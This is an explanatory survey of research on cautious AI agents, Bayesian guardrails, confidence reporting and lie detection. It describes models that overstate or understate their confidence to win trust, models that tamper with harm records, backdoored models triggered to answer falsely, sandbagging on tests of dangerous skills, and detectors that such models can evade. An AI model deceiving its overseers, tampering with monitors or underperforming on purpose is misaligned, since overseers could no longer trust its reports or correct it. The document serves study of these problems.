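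Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and a familiar plan 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The new plan has the higher average. With $\beta=0.95$ the agent considers all three models and chooses the familiar plan, because its worst case is 0.4 and the new plan's is 0. With $\beta=0.85$ it ignores the third model and chooses the new plan.

An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor in proportion to their weights, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the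 mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero.

Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the starting weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. If $\beta$ is high enough to include $\mu_E$, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

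The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but they need a very high $\beta$. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%, while a $\beta$ of 0.95 guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a program can recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory. It does not protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

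### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

The pessimistic agent can behave quite differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns twice the reward, so the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an agent that only tries to imitate a human demonstrator.

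This agent keeps a weighted set of models of the demonstrator. A model counts as a leading one if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator:

$$p(a)=\min_{i\in\text{leading}}p_i(a),\qquad p(\text{ask})=1-\sum_a p(a)$$

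If one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives "left" 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the agent goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. If a third leading model is certain that the demonstrator would stop, each action's lowest probability across the models is zero, so the agent always asks.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model of the demonstrator always remains among the leading models, where $w$ is its starting weight. As long as it does, the agent is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. Events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator also remain unlikely under the agent, although the bound on their probability improves only slowly as the events become rarer. The agent asks the demonstrator less and less often, because the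 expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite.

The method was tested on a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about 530,000 possible models and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the agent asked in roughly 4% of those cases. The theorem's upper limit on requests for help is far higher, about $2\times10^{50}$ for this example if all models start with equal weight, so it gives no useful estimate of how much help an agent will need.

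The paper names two main weaknesses. The true demonstrator must be among the models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and the designers must set $\alpha$ well below a starting weight they don't know.

### A guardrail based on cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule to a separate guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail weights many theories of the world by how well they fit the data. It rejects an action if the probability of harm under any leading theory is above a threshold.

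Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.062, so a guardrail that uses the average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. If the third theory counts as a leading one, the cautious guardrail uses 0.5 and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues define the leading theories with the same $\alpha$ rule. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk.

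Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions, in which the agent seeks high rewards but any reward above a certain limit causes an explosion and ends the game. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The guarantee therefore greatly reduces performance even in a game with at most 1,024 theories, and they list excessive caution among the open problems.

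### A hypothesis that agrees with the truth until it matters

An objection to all three designs is that a false hypothesis can make the same predictions as the true one until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm. Until then, Bayes' rule can't lower the false hypothesis's weight relative to the true one's. An agent that trusted a single best hypothesis, or an average dominated by the false one, could take the harmful action as soon as the predictions diverged.

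The rule of Cohen and colleagues addresses this problem, because the false hypothesis can't make the agent act alone. Suppose the true demonstrator would take a dangerous action with probability 0.001, while a deceptive model puts it at 0.9. The agent takes that action with probability at most 0.001. If the only alternative is a safe action, the agent takes it with probability 0.1 and otherwise asks the demonstrator. In that case, the deception has created false doubt and led the agent to ask one question. When the demonstrator responds by choosing the safe action, the deceptive model's weight falls about tenfold relative to the true model's.

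There may be many such models, each diverging at a different time. Cohen and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the agent can rule out false models only one by one and the true model gains weight very slowly. They acknowledge that the worst-case limit on the number of questions depends heavily on the true model's starting weight. The true model must also remain among the leading ones, so if deceptive models together have a million times its weight, $\alpha$ has to be below one in a million. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the agent ask more often.

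Cohen and Hutter's proof depends on a hypothesis of this kind. Their model $\mu_E$ matches the truth until the catastrophe, and because observations can't rule it out, it keeps the agent cautious.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case where the data can favour the false theory. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the system records harm. They agree as long as the recording works. If it fails, or the agent tampers with it, the new data match the second theory, and the true one loses weight. Bengio and colleagues accept that the true theory can't be expected to outweigh the false one. They reply that with a small enough $\alpha$, both will very probably be among the leading theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt. This argument no longer applies once an attempt has succeeded.

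These replies assume that the Bayesian weights are exact and that one of the hypotheses considered is true. A practical system would have to estimate the weights with a neural network. If all the hypotheses it finds share an error, they will agree and the system will act, just as the reward models agreed when they all gave an exploit a 9. A language model used as the estimator might also misreport its belief. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which could happen if training rewards the agent for getting its actions approved.

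## Models that deceive while reporting their own belief

A language model's stated confidence is part of its output, so it can be false, like anything else the model writes. Suppose an operator acts on an answer only if the model states a confidence of at least 0.8. A model that has learned this rule, and whose goals depend on people accepting its answers, could state 0.8 when its own estimate is 0.2. A model that gains from seeming incapable might instead understate its confidence so that a person takes over an unwanted task, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills so that its developer does not restrict it. The model doesn't need humanlike motives to do this, only an aim, given by training or a prompt, that honest reports would hinder. Unlike the outside attacks on verbalised confidence, this deception doesn't require anyone to tamper with the question.

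### What a false report costs

As explained earlier, a proper scoring rule favours honest reports only if the model gains nothing else from its answer. The Brier score shows how large another gain must be to make a false report pay. Let $p$ be the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and $q$ the confidence it reports. Its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the report, so that term is the penalty for misreporting. With a belief of 0.2, the expected score is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.52 for a report of 0.8. The penalty for overstating is therefore 0.36, and overstating is still the better choice whenever being trusted is worth more than that on the same scale.

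Small exaggerations are penalized much less, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the model's report and its belief. Suppose the operator accepts answers reported at 0.8 or above, and acceptance is worth only 0.04 to the model. The model then gains by reporting 0.8 whenever its belief is between 0.6 and 0.8. A calibration check would show that answers reported at 0.8 are correct less than 80% of the time, provided the model reports the same way on questions whose answers the checker knows.

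Trust may also rise steadily with stated confidence. If each report brings an extra gain of $bq$, the best report is

$$q=p+\frac{b}{2}.$$

With $b=0.2$, every report is 0.1 too high, capped at 1. Reports below the cap keep their order, so the AUROC would barely change, and only a calibration check would expose the exaggeration. A negative $b$ produces understatement in the same way.

### Training models to report calibrated confidence

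Several groups used scoring rules in 2025 and 2026 to train the confidence that language models state. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs the model nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier term from this reward:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. An honest report is therefore best, and it earns $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 0.2 chance earns 0.04. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated but earns nothing.

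Some other proper scoring rules would reward deliberately wrong answers. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, an honest report on an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. The model could get 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted bounded rule avoids this problem, but the logarithmic score is unbounded. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to train the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer.

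Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. After training with the ordinary reward, the model had an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as one would expect if it claimed certainty about every answer. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1%, the ECE 0.03 and the AUROC 0.69. The improvement carried over only in part to six other datasets, where the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training.

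Related methods differ mainly in what they score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over users with different confidence thresholds for accepting an answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' method, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

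Damani and colleagues used the score as the whole reward in their experiments, and they show that a model can learn to report its confidence well when no other incentive competes with the score.

### Separate questions about belief and commitment

A single confidence rating is ambiguous when a model deceives, because the model may defend an answer firmly while rating it as probably false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for two ratings with every answer. The first, commitment, is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. The second, reported belief, is how likely the model says the answer is to be factually correct. Each rating had ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

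They tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios that put the model under pressure to mislead someone, and MASK has 334 items on known facts and disinformation. Each model answered under five instructions. Two did not ask for a falsehood, though one of these asked for a persuasive answer. The other three asked for an incorrect answer, the first plainly, the second in a way that seemed honest, and the third in a way that seemed both honest and completely certain. GPT-5-Nano then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the ratings, and judged whether the response was deceptive.

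When told to give a false answer, the models reported little belief in it, with averages from 0.05 to 0.12. Telling them to sound certain as well as seem honest raised their commitment in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but never changed their reported belief by more than 0.035. On ThoughtCrime, for example, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief went from 0.07 to 0.05.

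The wording of the test may explain part of this contrast. The instruction to sound certain told the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify. The answer format labeled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so a model could reasonably apply the instruction only to the commitment rating. The result therefore doesn't show that the belief rating would stay low if an instruction asked the model to inflate it.

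The models might also have reported low belief only because they had been asked for a wrong answer. To check this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction. Qwen and GPT-OSS still reported a belief of about 0.05 in their deceptive ThoughtCrime answers. On the other two benchmarks, belief usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

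Commitment seems closer to what readers notice. In a blind test, people compared two deceptive responses to the same prompt, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they chose the one with higher commitment as more likely to influence them. The responses also differed in wording and content, so the test does not show that commitment caused the preference.

Training can raise commitment even when commitment isn't an explicit target. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 dilemmas in which the target answer was the unethical option. Among items on which the model was deceptive both before and after fine-tuning, the share of responses with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK. Average belief across all responses hardly changed. When later asked about its own deceptive responses, the fine-tuned model identified at least 95% of them as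 deceptive.

### Detecting deception from low belief

Operators are more likely to worry about deception that nobody requested. DeceptionBench and MASK can elicit it because their scenarios give the model a reason to mislead. When the models were given a neutral instruction, GPT-5-Nano judged 47% of Qwen's DeceptionBench responses deceptive, 57% of GLM's and 11% of GPT-OSS's. The table shows the average belief the models reported and how well each rating detected unrequested deception.

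| Model | Benchmark | Belief, deceptive responses | Belief, other responses | AUROC, low belief | AUROC, low commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DeceptionBench | 0.348 | 0.808 | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| Qwen | MASK | 0.255 | 0.714 | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| GLM | DeceptionBench | 0.582 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.558 |
| GLM | MASK | 0.260 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.649 |
| GPT-OSS | DeceptionBench | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.600 | 0.504 |
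| GPT-OSS | MASK | 0.667 | 0.804 | 0.677 | 0.543 |

Asking whether an answer is true worked better than asking whether the model could defend it. But for GPT-OSS, belief was a weak signal, and on DeceptionBench its average belief was slightly higher for deceptive responses than for others. Those figures come from only 27 and 24 deceptive responses with usable ratings.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5-Nano agreed well with human annotators, but in a comparison of 600 responses it agreed with two other AI judges only about 80% of the time and with a third 70% of the time. An AUROC measured against these labels shows how well belief predicts GPT-5-Nano's decisions.

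Low belief is also hard to interpret for some of these responses. In one scenario, the model plays a seller of counterfeit luxury goods who wants customers to think the goods are genuine. Qwen advised describing the goods' luxurious appearance without naming a brand, and gave this advice a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05. Advice is not a factual claim, so the low rating may reflect disapproval of the advice more than doubt about its truth. A monitor could still use such a rating, but it would detect something broader than lies.

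Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99, but these are misleading because they pool the responses to all five instructions. For example, GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.992 on ThoughtCrime. None of its responses were deceptive under the two instructions that didn't ask for falsehood, and 98% to 100% were deceptive under the three that did. A belief rating that depended only on whether the instruction asked for falsehood would do as well. Suppose there were 100 responses to each instruction, and the rating was 0.05 when the instruction asked for falsehood and 0.9 when it didn't. There would be 297 deceptive responses and 203 others. Each deceptive response would rank correctly against 200 of the others and tie with three, which gives an AUROC of 0.993. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled figures partly measure differences between prompts.

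### False answers with high reported belief

Low belief can't reveal a false answer if the model also rates that answer as true. Asad and colleagues tested this with backdoored models that other researchers had published. The models had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the question came with a trigger (a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp). The prompts contained no instruction to lie. Six of the twelve published combinations of model and trigger behaved reliably enough to include.

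| Model | Trigger | False answers when triggered | Average belief in false answers | AUROC, low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Name | 48.5% | 0.844 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Time | 80.0% | 0.604 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Greeting | 72.5% | 0.548 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Time | 96.5% | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Name | 94.0% | 0.866 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Greeting | 59.5% | 0.448 | 0.85 |

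Detection fell to chance for Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger. Its average belief was 0.866 for false answers and 0.889 for correct answers to questions without the trigger. Commitment and average token probability did no better, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.45. For the other combinations of model and trigger, low belief still helped somewhat to detect false answers. Token probabilities sometimes did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 for Gemma with the time trigger.

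The original training examples asked for one word, true or false, so an attacker may not need to train the belief rating to plant such a backdoor. Unlike the backdoor described earlier, which makes language models look uncertain, this one lets false answers pass the check.

Asad and colleagues say the two name-triggered models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, the answers are errors learned in training, not lies. GPT-5-Nano judged only 11% to 25% of the false answers in the six combinations to be deceptive. But a model that had learned to keep up the lie in its belief ratings would produce the same numbers, so the experiment can't distinguish false belief from deception. An operator who relies on the belief rating would accept the false answer in either case.

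Asad and colleagues did not test a model trained to misreport its belief. Their main experiments, which produced AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 for Qwen and GLM, also gave the models no evident incentive to misreport, since no consequence depended on the belief rating. To avoid detection, a deceptive model could report a belief of 0.95, and without a scoring rule it would face no penalty. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide whatever the monitor checks for.

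### Lie detectors that use other evidence

If a model might misreport its belief, an overseer can look for evidence elsewhere, such as in its reasoning or its internal activations. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four such detectors at the AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To test a detector, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes. Finding that out is itself a form of lie detection, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed.

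A model trained to say something false may come to believe it or simply repeat it as a learned response. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. One model, trained to think its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations.

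They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with hidden behaviours that appear in their reasoning. One kind treats the user as female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. The two kinds of model with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of new situations when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The researchers also tested 31 ordinary models prompted to lie about facts they knew.

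The first detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and answer. The second, the Apollo probe, is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations while the model writes a statement. The third, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no" after a question about whether it lied. The fourth checks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across 50 unrelated questions.

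The next table gives median results for all but the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
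| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on models trained to lie. Part of the Apollo probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers. If the false-alarm rate was also 1% in the new test, the probe caught only about 5% of the lies. A threshold error had also inflated an earlier result for this type of probe. Its designers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting the code that set the threshold.

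The drop has different causes for different detectors. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance on models that were only prompted, not trained, to keep the user's gender secret, so they apparently detect this kind of lie poorly. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its lower result on the trained models probably comes from the training.

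The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, so the models tended to reveal that belief in their own reasoning. A model whose reasoning looked honest would be much harder for this judge to catch.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models, but that test covered only prompted lies, and Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade the detectors. They conclude that current methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal, though a weak signal could still help an auditor decide where to look.

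Asad and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations while it judged its own earlier responses. The probe identified the deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the same probe did no better than randomly chosen measurements on activations from when the model wrote those responses. A model may be able to recognise deception when asked about it without representing it in the same way while deceiving.

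### Feigned inability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was told to pursue progress in mathematics and that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning about deployment, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat to it, the experiment shows that a model can respond to such an incentive, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary test.

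*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower in far fewer than one in a thousand tests. Such a low score suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

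This test did not detect small language models prompted to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly chose answers by their position in the list. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks the third gets 25% right, the same as expected from guessing. Shuffling the options can reveal this pattern. However, according to the paper, a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a model that does not know the answers.

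A model can fake inability and remain calibrated, so confidence reports don't solve the problem. If it deliberately answers a quarter of the questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.25 each time, its ECE is zero, and a calibration audit like the one proposed for the dishonest lender would show no gap. The audit could detect only a model that, like the lender's, gives correct answers and understates its confidence in them.

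The reward used by Damani and colleagues discourages deliberate failure during training. A model that believes its answer is 90% likely to be correct earns 0.81 on average if it gives that answer and reports 0.9, but 0 if it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence. Reporting 0.4 for the same good answer lowers the average reward by only 0.25, so the model loses less by understating its confidence than by failing. But a test of dangerous skills may not use this reward, and a model that expects restrictions after a high score has something to gain by failing.

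An evaluator can also try to recover the hidden ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work that did this by adding random noise to a model, which can raise its score if it is underperforming on purpose. Comparing performance under different conditions may also help. Cooney and colleagues trained one kind of model that does badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language. It denies this when asked, but on 94% of new mathematics questions it reasoned about underperforming. An evaluator who could not read that reasoning could still expose the model by asking the questions in French, but would first have to suspect that the language mattered.
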